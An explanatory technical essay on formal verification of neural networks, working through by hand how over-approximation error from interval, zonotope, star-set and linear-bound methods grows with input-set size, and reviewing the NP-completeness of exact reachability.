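# Over-approximation error and input-set size in neural network verification

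## What a neural network verifier computes, and the claim about input-set size

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods concerned with proving statements about what a trained neural network will do. Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and leaves infinitely many others unchecked. A verifier takes a set of inputs and tries to prove that the network produces an acceptable output for every input in the set. Engineers want such proofs for networks in aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a single bad output can injure someone.

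The time and memory the proofs take depend on both the network and the set of inputs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) argues that the input set matters most, and that methods that can handle large networks do so only for small input sets. Judging that claim requires some terminology, because a verifier can fail either by running too long or by returning an answer too vague to use.

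### Networks, input sets and reachable sets

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each sum. This is an affine map, written Wx + b, where the matrix W and the vector b hold values learned in training. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each sum separately. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z): it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. A network with two such layers and a plain affine output computes

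h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂), y = W₃h₂ + b₃.

Each entry of h₁ or h₂ is the output of one neuron. In an image classifier, y holds one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In a controller, y may be a steering command.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), states the verification problem in a form that fits most tools. For a network that computes a function f, the user specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property to prove is that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. The input set is usually a box, meaning a range for each input variable. If all the ranges have the same width, half that width is the radius of the box. A radius of 0.01 around an image lets each pixel value change by up to 0.01 in either direction, independently of the others.

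The reachable set contains exactly the outputs that the network produces on X. If the verifier had this set, it would only have to check whether the set lies inside Y. Computing the reachable set exactly can take far too long, so most tools compute an enclosure, also called an over-approximation, which provably contains the reachable set and may contain more. The excess is the over-approximation error. The tightness ratio is the size of the enclosure divided by the size of the reachable set, so a ratio of 1 means that the enclosure is exact. If a network's single output ranges from 0 to 4 and the enclosure runs from −1 to 7, the tightness ratio is 8/4 = 2.

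### Proved, refuted or unknown

Suppose the property to verify is that the output stays below 5. The property is true, since the output never exceeds 4. But the enclosure reaches 7, so it includes unsafe values from 5 to 7. The verifier cannot tell from the enclosure alone that the network never produces these values, so it can conclude nothing. An enclosure from −0.5 to 4.8 would also be inexact, but it would be enough for a proof. The proof succeeds if the error is smaller than the safety margin, so a property with a generous margin can be proved even with a rather loose enclosure.

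For a classifier, the same check compares several outputs. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) computes an interval of possible scores for each class. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the right class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. If the right class's interval overlaps another, the check proves nothing, because the intervals can overlap even when the right class always has the highest score, for instance when two scores rise and fall together.

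A verifier therefore has three possible answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes as 1, −1 and 0. The value 1 means that the verifier has proved the property, −1 means that it has found a counterexample (a concrete input in X whose output breaks the property), and 0 means that the result is unknown. When the result is unknown, the property may hold, as in the example above, or it may fail. For one of their image classifiers, Tran and colleagues got "unknown" from approximate analysis, but exact analysis found a misclassified image. Some of the solvers that Liu and colleagues describe return "violated" whenever the enclosure extends outside Y, even though the property may hold. Below, such a result counts as unknown.

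A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Enclosure methods are sound by construction, because if a set that contains the reachable set fits inside Y, the reachable set does too. Researchers treat soundness as almost non-negotiable. In the annual tool competition, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

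A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query as true or false. Computing a single enclosure is sound but incomplete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual route to completeness: when the bounds are too loose, the tool divides the query into parts, computes new bounds for each part, and repeats. This is called splitting, and it can be done by input region or by the sign of a neuron's input. Because completeness assumes unlimited time, a complete tool that hits its time limit leaves the query undecided, as does an incomplete tool whose enclosure is too big.

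### Where the difficulty sits

Verification would be easy if a network contained only affine maps. ReLU neurons make it hard, but only those whose input can fall on both sides of the bend at zero. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that a neuron's input takes over the input set. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs its input unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases it acts as an affine map. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable.

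If no neuron is unstable over an input set, the network is a single affine map on that set, and the reachable set takes little compute to calculate exactly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reluplex* that some earlier work had relied on this by considering only input regions small enough that each ReLU is either always active or always inactive.

The basic reason a larger input set makes a proof harder is that it can make stable neurons unstable. Take a neuron whose input is x − 0.5, and a box centred on x = 0.8. With radius 0.2, the neuron's input runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the neuron is stable. With radius 0.4, the input runs from −0.1 to 0.7, so the neuron is unstable. Replacing an input set with a larger one that contains it can widen a neuron's true range but never narrow it, so unstable neurons stay unstable and stable ones may become unstable.

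A tool can handle an unstable neuron by splitting or by relaxation. Splitting treats the negative and positive cases separately, which keeps the analysis exact but adds cases. Relaxation replaces the graph of the ReLU with a simpler set that contains it, usually a convex one such as a triangle. This avoids the extra cases but includes points that are not on the graph.

### The shapes that tools use

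Layer-by-layer analysis also needs a way to store sets. A box stores one lower and one upper bound per neuron, and interval propagation passes such a box through the network. This takes very little computation, but a box cannot express any relation between neurons. If two neurons always rise together, the box still includes points where one is high and the other low.

A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding a centre to a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Neurons can share coefficients, which lets a zonotope represent how their values vary together. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre.

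A star set need not be symmetric. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) define it in *NNV3* as the set of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Pα ≤ q. The ImageStar of Tran and colleagues is a star set whose centre and generators are images. If one pixel of a greyscale image may change by up to 2 in either direction, the ImageStar consists of the original image as its centre, one generator image that is zero except at that pixel, and the condition −2 ≤ α ≤ 2.

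A polytope is a region defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, so boxes and zonotopes are special cases. Star sets represent the same shapes as polytopes, but in a form that makes affine maps easier to apply, because a tool transforms only the centre and the generators and leaves the inequalities unchanged.

These shapes lose precision in different places. Applying ReLU to a box gives exactly another box, so interval propagation loses precision only at the affine maps, which tilt and shear the box. Zonotopes and star sets pass through affine maps exactly but lose precision at unstable neurons. All of these shapes remain in use. Among the 2025 entrants whose methods Kaulen and colleagues list, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, and nnenum and NNV use star sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output and combines them with splitting.

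### Small and large input sets

Most published verification concerns small input sets. Verifiers usually check local robustness, which means that a classifier keeps its answer under any slight change to the pixels of a given image. Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated radius. According to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), nearly all existing work specifies correct behaviour through such neighbourhoods around reference points, each covering only a tiny convex region of the input space.

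The size of an input set here means the width of its ranges. The number of inputs is a separate difficulty. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the box around it has 784 dimensions, but it is still small because it is narrow in every dimension.

Proofs about small boxes don't cover the inputs between them. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) listed this as a drawback of local robustness, which concerns one point at a time and need not carry over to unchecked points. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) found that the verified regions around reference inputs were too small to cover inputs from the test set. For images, widening the box is not a simple fix. A box that admits every possible pixel value consists almost entirely of meaningless noise, and a property such as "the network classifies the input as a 7" is false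 on it. The boxes in the literature are therefore small partly because of the properties being verified, and a perfect verifier would not change that.

Verifying a controller can require a larger input set. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks built as an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists each network's five inputs as the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. The output is one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. This property covers every distance beyond a threshold, combined with whole ranges of angles and speeds. The designer cannot reduce it to a neighbourhood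 of one recorded encounter, because they do not know which encounter will occur.

Safety properties often require something to hold wherever the system may operate, so the definition of safety itself calls for a wide input set. Proofs about isolated states, however many, do not establish such a property unless the regions around those states cover the whole operating range.

However, the ACAS Xu networks are small, with 300 ReLU neurons each. The image classifiers VGG16 and VGG19, which served as examples of large networks in 2020, have more than 100 million parameters, according to *NNV*, a paper on the verification tool of that name. Success on ACAS Xu therefore does not contradict the claim about input-set size, which concerns large networks combined with large input sets.

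### The claim of 2020

Tran and colleagues made the claim in the closing discussion of *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, after running their method on image classifiers that included VGG16 and VGG19. They called the size of the input set the most important factor in the performance of verification approaches, and complained that the literature had focused mainly on network size. In the extended preprint, they say they believe that all methods, including their own, are "scalable for large networks only for small input sets". They are more cautious in the conference version, where the sentence begins "We hypothesize" and refers to "existing methods".

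Both versions name three things that explode when the input set is large: computation time, memory use, and conservativeness, their term for over-approximation error. In exact analysis, a larger input set causes more splits, so the tool has more sets to process and store. Approximate analysis keeps a single set per layer and usually saves time, but it adds a new variable and a new generator wherever it avoids a split, which quickly increases memory use. An ImageStar entering the second convolutional layer of VGG19 has 224 × 224 × 64 entries, about 3.2 million numbers, and so does each of its generators. Tran and colleagues estimate that 100 avoided splits in the previous layer would require about 2.4 GB.

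The mechanism is plausible, and the researchers are honest about the limits of their own tool, but the claim is not a theorem. Their experiments covered a handful of image classifiers, and for the main comparison they re-implemented the competing methods themselves, so the results are thin support for a statement about all methods. The claim is also vague because it sets no threshold for "small" or "large". On a weak reading, it means only that proofs get harder as the input set grows, which hardly anyone would dispute. The stronger reading, that no current method gives useful answers for a large network on a large input set, is the one worth testing.

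Tumlin and colleagues, from the group behind NNV and including one of the 2020 co-authors, still warn that exact analysis of large networks can become intractable as the number of unstable activations grows. For such cases, their tool offers a mode that samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the stronger reading. Arithmetic on a very small network can show where the excess comes from, but not how large it gets in practice. Proofs about worst-case complexity apply to whole families of methods, but a typical network may be far from the worst case. The most direct test is to measure the error on one network as its input set grows. Competition results show what tools can finish within a time limit, on input sets that the benchmark's proposers chose. Feedback control is harder because errors can feed back into later input sets.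 The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods for this setting often had large over-approximation errors. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) changes the network instead of the verifier. It reports the smallest input radius at which its enclosure becomes smaller than the one from zonotopes, so which method is tighter can depend on the size of the input set.

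## How an enclosure's error grows with the input set, calculated by hand

### One neuron

Relaxation adds error only at unstable neurons, so its growth is easiest to follow on one of them. Let a neuron's input z run from l to u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of its output, a = max(0, z), is flat at zero from l to 0 and then climbs with slope 1 to the point (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed this bent line with three linear inequalities:

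a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third one is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. Together the three enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is why this is called the triangle relaxation. No smaller convex set contains the graph, because the corners lie on the graph and any convex set containing them contains the whole triangle.

Left of zero the upper line climbs while the graph stays flat, and right of zero the graph climbs faster than the line. The gap between them is therefore largest at the bend, z = 0, where it equals

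−ul/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 3, the gap is 0.75. An input of 0 produces an output of 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to 0.75.

Now let the interval widen around a fixed centre d > 0, with half-width r, so that l = d − r and u = d + r. While r ≤ d, the neuron is stable and the gap is zero. Beyond that point,

gap = (r + d)(r − d)/(2r) = (r² − d²)/(2r).

For d = 1 the gap is 0 at r = 1, 0.75 at r = 2, 2.4 at r = 5 and 4.95 at r = 10. It increases continuously from zero and approaches r/2, so it grows without bound. A neuron centred at −d has the same gap, since d appears in the formula only as d².

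In a whole layer, the error grows faster at first, because a wider input set enlarges the gap at each unstable neuron and also makes more neurons unstable. As a rough model, suppose that every neuron's input has half-width r and that the distances d are spread evenly, with ρ neurons per unit of distance. The gaps then add up to about ρr²/3, so doubling the radius quadruples the total. Once every neuron in the layer is unstable, the growth falls back towards linear.

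### What each method keeps and what it loses

The simplest way to carry a set through many layers is interval propagation. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, write each box as a centre c and a list of half-widths δ. An affine layer Wx + b moves the centre to Wc + b and turns the half-widths into |W|δ, where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The absolute values appear because, for each neuron, the method assumes that every input is at the worst end of its range. At a ReLU layer, the method applies max(0, z) to both ends of each range.

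Since a box ignores how neurons vary together, that worst case may be impossible, even in a network with two affine layers and no ReLU. Let both weight matrices be

W₁ = W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

and let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−r, r]. The first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, each of which ranges over [−2r, 2r]. The second computes h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ and h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂. The true half-width of each output is therefore 2r. Interval propagation gives 4r, because it adds the largest h₁ to the largest h₂. But h₁ reaches 2r only when x₂ = r, and h₂ reaches 2r only when x₂ = −r.

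Mao and colleagues prove the general version for affine layers without ReLUs. With two layers and input half-widths r, the exact output half-widths are |W₂W₁|r, and interval propagation gives |W₂||W₁|r. The second can be larger because it takes absolute values before summing, so terms of opposite sign can't cancel. The two agree for every input box only if no two paths between the same input and output make contributions of opposite sign. Nonnegative weights satisfy this condition, but it is very restrictive for an ordinary network.

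A zonotope avoids this loss through its shared coefficients. If x₁ = rβ₁ and x₂ = rβ₂, then h₁ = rβ₁ + rβ₂ and h₂ = rβ₁ − rβ₂. Their sum is 2rβ₁, which is exact. The method has to approximate activation functions. Ladner and Althoff describe the procedure for each neuron in *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification*: compute the range of the input, fit a line to the activation function over that range, find the fit's largest error, and add this error as a new generator with its own coefficient.

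For an unstable ReLU, a common choice is a line of slope u/(u − l) placed halfway up the gap, with an error of up to half the gap in either direction. The zonotope then keeps the linear part of the neuron's dependence on the inputs but loses the error's dependence on them, because the new coefficient can vary independently of the inputs. It also allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces.

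The third approach keeps a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each neuron. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN. DeepPoly, published a year later, works in much the same way. For each neuron, it stores a numerical range and two linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons, according to *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025).

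The tool bounds an output by back-substitution. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of neurons in the last hidden layer and replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for neurons with positive weights and the lower line for neurons with negative weights. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. This gives a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons, and the tool repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. Over a box, the maximum of the final expression is its value at the centre plus r times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Input terms that cancel do so before the tool takes absolute values, so the method is exact on the affine example above.

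The upper line of an unstable ReLU is the top side of the triangle. For the lower line, any a = αz with α between 0 and 1 is sound, but the tool must choose one, whereas the triangle has two lower sides. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual rule, which minimises the area between the two lines by setting α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. α-CROWN, a refinement from *Fast and Complete* (2020), instead adjusts the slopes in repeated small steps to tighten the final bound.

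A tool can also keep the whole triangle for every neuron and pass all the inequalities to a linear programming solver, which finds the largest and smallest outputs that satisfy them. Ehlers first computed l and u for each neuron with interval arithmetic, then had the solver minimise and maximise each neuron's value, and used the tighter ranges to draw smaller triangles. Each improvement requires many more solver runs.

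Greater precision takes more time with the other methods as well. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* estimates that a zonotope with q generators takes time proportional to n²qκ in a network of κ layers with at most n neurons each, and q grows with the number of neurons. CROWN takes time proportional to n³κ² because every neuron needs its own backward pass.

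### A network whose output stops growing

The methods differ more clearly on a network with two ReLUs and one input:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The network clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. For x below 0, both neurons output zero, so y = 0. For x between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active, so y = x. For x above 1, both are active and the x terms cancel, leaving y = 1.

The input set is [0.5 − r, 0.5 + r]. Up to r = 0.5, neither neuron is unstable, and every method gives the exact output width of 2r. For larger r, the true output range stays at [0, 1].

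Interval propagation bounds the first ReLU by [0, r + 0.5] and the second by [0, r − 0.5]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [0.5 − r, 0.5 + r], which has width 2r. The output could reach the upper end only if the first neuron were at its maximum while the second was at zero, but both neurons reach their maximums at x = 0.5 + r.

The calculation with linear bounds is short enough to do in full at r = 1, where x runs from −0.5 to 1.5. The first neuron's upper line is 0.75(x + 0.5). The second neuron enters with a minus sign, so an upper bound on y needs its lower line, α(x − 1):

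y ≤ 0.75(x + 0.5) − α(x − 1).

The second neuron's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the usual rule sets α = 0. The upper bound then reaches its maximum of 1.5 at x = 1.5, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel, and the upper bound is 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125 for every x. The same steps for the lower bound give −0.5 with the usual rule and −0.125 with the best slope. The usual rule gave looser bounds for the two neurons together because it minimizes the area at each neuron separately.

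Here the full triangle relaxation gives the same bounds as the best slopes. For r ≥ 0.5, its upper bound is (r + 0.5)²/(2r), at x = 1, and its lower bound is −(r − 0.5)²/(2r), at x = 0. The difference between them is r + 1/(4r). A zonotope with the parallel lines described earlier gives a difference of 1 + r − 1/(4r).

| Radius r | True width | Triangle relaxation, or linear bounds with the best slopes | Zonotope | Intervals, or linear bounds with the usual slopes |
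|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.125 | 2.875 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.05 | 5.95 | 10 |

Since the true width is 1, these figures are also the tightness ratios. At r = 5, the better methods have roughly half the error of the worst one, but their error still grows. Even with all three sides of each triangle, the relaxation treats the neurons as too independent of each other. At x = 1, it allows the first neuron's output to be at the top of its triangle while the second's is at the bottom of its own.

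The property that y stays below 1.5 holds at every radius. At r = 1, the triangle relaxation proves it with an upper bound of 1.125, and so does the zonotope with 1.375. Intervals fail to prove it because their bound is exactly 1.5. At r = 2, the triangle relaxation gives 1.5625, and none of the methods in the table can prove the property, although the network's outputs are the same as before. Splitting the input range at 0 and 1 would restore exactness but would require three analyses instead of one.

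### How errors compound

So far each error has come from one pair of layers. In a deeper network, an error from an early layer becomes part of the input to every later layer. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) calls this accumulation of error the wrapping effect and states, citing earlier work, that it correlates strongly with the size of the input set.

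With interval propagation, depth alone can make the enclosure much too wide. In a network of ten copies of the layer [[1, 1], [1, −1]], each pair of layers doubles the true half-width but quadruples the interval one, so they end at 32r and 1,024r respectively. Mao and colleagues find similar behaviour with random weights. Their measure is the inverse of the tightness ratio used here, computed from average widths. It is about 0.056 for a two-layer network without ReLUs and with 500 neurons in the middle, so the interval enclosure is about 18 times too wide. The excess grows at least exponentially with depth. Their calculation is for untrained networks, and trained weights can behave differently. The radius doesn't affect the result, because in an affine network a wider box scales the true set and the enclosure by the same factor.

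With ReLUs, how the error compounds depends on the input set's radius, because a tool classifies a neuron as unstable based on its computed range rather than its true range. For example, suppose a third ReLU takes 2 − y as its input, where y is the output of the clipping network. The true value of y always lies in [0, 1], so 2 − y lies in [1, 2], and the third neuron is always active and needs no relaxation.

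A tool can establish this only while its upper bound on y is at most 2. That bound passes 2 at r = 1.5 with intervals, at about r = 2.12 with the zonotope, and at about r = 2.91 with the triangle relaxation. Beyond these radii the tool has to treat a stable neuron as unstable. At r = 5 the triangle relaxation places 2 − y between −1.025 and 4.025, which adds a gap of about 0.82 at a neuron that should have none. With intervals the gap is about 2.3. Such a gap widens the ranges in the next layer and can make more stable neurons look unstable there.

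Back-substitution carries the dependence on the inputs through all the layers, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The slope and height of each upper line still depend on the l and u computed for that neuron, so loose ranges early in the network give loose lines in later layers.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* measured how the excess changed with depth in networks trained to fit a function of one variable. At a radius of 0.05, the average tightness ratio rose from 1.08 with two layers to 1.44 with eight for zonotopes, and from 1.07 to 1.26 for CROWN. The ratio for α-CROWN never exceeded 1.004, but at eight layers α-CROWN took 4,330 milliseconds per input interval, compared with 54 for CROWN. The ratio for interval propagation fell with depth, from 3.58 to 1.05, because of the networks' unusual design. Each network consists of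 two subnetworks whose weights are never negative, so terms cannot cancel inside either one.

The same researchers also varied the radius. At eight layers, increasing the radius a hundredfold made the zonotope enclosure about 1,200 times larger, so the ratio of its size to the radius grew by a factor of twelve. An enclosure that grew in proportion to its input set would have become 100 times larger. These networks are very small and have a single input, so the results illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of the effect's size in an image classifier.

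### Absolute error and tightness ratio

"The error grows with the input set" can mean that the enclosure exceeds the reachable set by a larger amount or by a larger proportion. In the affine example with intervals, the excess half-width is 2r, which grows without limit, but the tightness ratio is 2 at every radius.

A proof succeeds only if the absolute error is smaller than the safety margin. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a two-class network takes inputs from the box [−1, 1]². The wrong class's score is always at least 0.3 below the right one's, but interval propagation allows it to be as much as 0.6 above. The error of 0.9 exceeds the margin of 0.3, so the proof fails. A narrower box usually reduces the error. It also tends to increase the margin, since a smaller set of inputs contains fewer difficult ones. Even interval propagation with a poor tightness ratio can therefore succeed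 if the input set is small enough.

The ratio shows how much of the difficulty comes from the method and how much from the spread of the network's own outputs. At small radii, the ratio depends on the method. Linear bounds are exact as long as no neuron is unstable. Zonotopes are too, although they lose their exact shape if the tool converts the final set to a box. Intervals can be loose even at these radii, but their ratio stays constant as the input box grows, until a neuron becomes unstable. Mao and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of neurons are unstable for the networks and radii commonly used in the literature. Where that holds, a good result from linear bounds mostly reflects layers that the tool didn't need to approximate.

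As more neurons become unstable, the ratio of linear bounds rises above 1, but it need not keep rising. When r is very large, the biases (the constants added in each layer) become negligible beside the values that depend on the inputs, and so does the position of the box's centre. The network then behaves like a copy of itself with all biases set to zero. Since ReLU(rz) = r·ReLU(z) for any positive r, doubling the box then doubles both the reachable set and the enclosure, so the ratio settles near the value it has for the bias-free copy on a box centred at zero.

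Halving the second term of the clipping network shows this levelling off:

y = ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(x − 1).

On the same input set, with r ≥ 0.5, the true width is r/2 + 0.75, and the triangle relaxation gives 0.75r + 0.5 + 1/(16r). The ratio of the relaxation's width to the true width is 1.05 at r = 1, 1.31 at r = 5 and 1.49 at r = 100, and it approaches 1.5 as r grows. For intervals, the ratio approaches 3. The absolute error of the triangle relaxation grows from 0.06 to 1.01 to 24.75 at the same three values of r, so a property with a fixed margin still becomes unprovable.

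The original clipping network is the exception because, without its bias, it computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is zero everywhere. Its true output therefore stays bounded while the enclosure keeps growing, and the ratio grows in proportion to r. The same happens to any network whose bias-free copy is constant, unless the method's enclosure of that copy is also a single point.

Few trained networks will meet this condition exactly, but the behaviour can appear over a limited range of radii. If a controller is trained to keep its steering command within fixed limits, its reachable set stops widening once the input set includes inputs that produce both extremes. Widening the input set further can then increase the enclosure's error without adding new outputs.

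## What is proved about the cost of exact analysis and the limits of relaxations

A tool can eliminate relaxation error by splitting at every unstable neuron, but it must then check every case the splits create. Some theorems concern how many cases exact analysis may need, and others concern how far even the best relaxation can be from the exact result.

### Exact analysis with star sets

Exact star-set analysis keeps a list of star sets whose union equals the set of values a layer can produce. The list starts with one star set, the input set. At an affine layer, the analysis transforms the centre and generators of every set on the list. At a ReLU layer, it takes the neurons one at a time and uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest input each neuron can receive from each set.

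If the neuron is stable on a set, the tool does not split the set. If it is unstable, the tool splits the set in two by adding a linear inequality to each half. In the half where the neuron's input is at least zero, nothing else changes. In the other half, the tool sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the centre and in every generator. Both halves are still star sets, so the method adds no over-approximation error.

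The clipping network from the hand calculations is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −0.5 and 1.5. As a star set, the input is x = 0.5 + α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first neuron's input changes sign at α = −0.5, so the tool cuts the set there. Where α ≤ −0.5, the second neuron's input is always negative, so the tool doesn't cut again. Where α ≥ −0.5, the second neuron's input changes sign at α = 0.5, so the tool makes a second cut there. The three resulting sets produce the outputs {0}, [0, 1] and {1}, and their union is exactly [0, 1].

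Each unstable neuron can at most double the number of sets, so N unstable neurons produce at most 2^N sets. Here N is 2, but only three of the four combinations occur, because the fourth would require x to be both below 0 and above 1.

### How many pieces an input set holds

Each combination of signs that occurs corresponds to a piece, a region of the input set on which the network is a single affine map. Enlarging the input set never reduces the number of pieces, because the larger set still includes part of every piece that the smaller set touches. How quickly the number rises depends on the network.

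For one hidden layer, geometry gives a limit well below 2^N when there are few inputs. Each neuron's input is zero along a flat surface (a point on a line, a line in a plane), and N such surfaces cut a space of d dimensions into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With one input the limit is N + 1. With five inputs and 50 neurons it is about 2.4 million, while 2^50 is about 10^15. The saving disappears when the input has at least as many dimensions as the layer has neurons, because the sum is then 2^N. That can easily happen with images.

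Depth also removes the saving. The function

t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

folds the interval [0, 1] in half: it climbs from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and comes back down to 0. Feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of folds, so a chain of k copies has 2^k pieces. Only one neuron in each copy is unstable. The chain therefore reaches the maximum of 2^N with a single input.

Its pieces all have the same width, so the number of pieces in an interval is roughly proportional to the interval's width. With ten copies, the whole interval has ten unstable neurons and 1,024 pieces. An input set of radius 0.05 around ½ has seven unstable neurons and 104 pieces, and one of radius 0.0005 has one unstable neuron and two pieces. If a network applies such a chain to each of five inputs separately, the piece counts multiply, so doubling the radius of a box much wider than the pieces increases the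 total about 32 times.

I built this network to be a worst case, and a trained network need not come anywhere near it. Because 2^N is an upper bound, it is a poor guide to what a particular classifier or controller will need.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A solver can get the same exact answer without listing the pieces. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the usual encoding of a ReLU as a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input z and output a, it introduces an extra variable s and a binary variable b:

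z = a − s, a ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, a ≤ M⁺(1 − b), s ≤ M⁻b.

If b = 0, then s = 0 and the output equals the input. If b = 1, the output is zero. The constants M⁺ and M⁻ must be large enough that z stays between −M⁻ and M⁺. Such constants are guaranteed to exist only if the specification bounds every input. Stable neurons need no binary variable, so N unstable neurons again lead to at most 2^N combinations.

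The solver usually avoids trying every assignment of the binary variables. It first lets each b take any value between 0 and 1. With M⁺ = u and M⁻ = −l, the last two constraints combine into a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. The solver starts from these triangles and replaces one with an exact case each time it fixes a binary variable. It can drop a case as soon as the bound for that case is good enough.

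On the clipping network at radius 2, the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 1.5625, too high to prove that y stays below 1.5. Fixing the first neuron's binary variable is enough to prove it. If the neuron is inactive, y is at most 0, and if it is active, the relaxation of the second neuron gives y ≤ 1. This proof uses two cases, whereas exact star-set analysis produces three sets. A wider input set adds binary variables and enlarges the remaining triangles, so the solver has to fix more binary variables before it can drop a case.

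Katz and colleagues found that the exponential worst case also mattered in practice. A solver that enumerated both states of every ReLU could handle only very small networks. Their algorithm lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLU constraints, repairs them one by one, and splits on a neuron only when necessary. In their experiments it could ignore many of the ReLUs, which cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

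### Why no fast algorithm is likely

These methods improve on enumeration but keep its exponential worst case. Results from complexity theory explain why researchers do not expect to remove it.

Sälzer and Lange state the problem of deciding, for a network with piecewise linear activations and linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, whether some input satisfies the input inequalities and has an output that satisfies the output inequalities. If the output inequalities describe unacceptable outputs, such an input is a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete, so a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of others for which none is known. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

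Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017, with a proof that contained mistakes. They encoded a logical formula as a network: each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary group of neurons is supposed to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that their group accepts every input in the range. They replaced it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

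which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the argument that a "yes" answer is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed the offending input as the proof, without showing that one exists with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on-or-off state of each ReLU instead, since a linear program can finish the check once those states are fixed.

The difficulty does not depend on depth. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the earlier version of their paper, already covered networks with one layer. In the construction of 2022, the input set is the box [0, 1]ⁿ, and the network computes

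y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − qⱼ).

Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. Each qⱼ adds the three terms of one clause, where a term is either an input or 1 minus an input. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only at the corners of the box, where every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is zero at a corner only if every clause contains a true term. So y reaches n/2 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and finding the exact maximum of this shallow network determines whether such an assignment exists.

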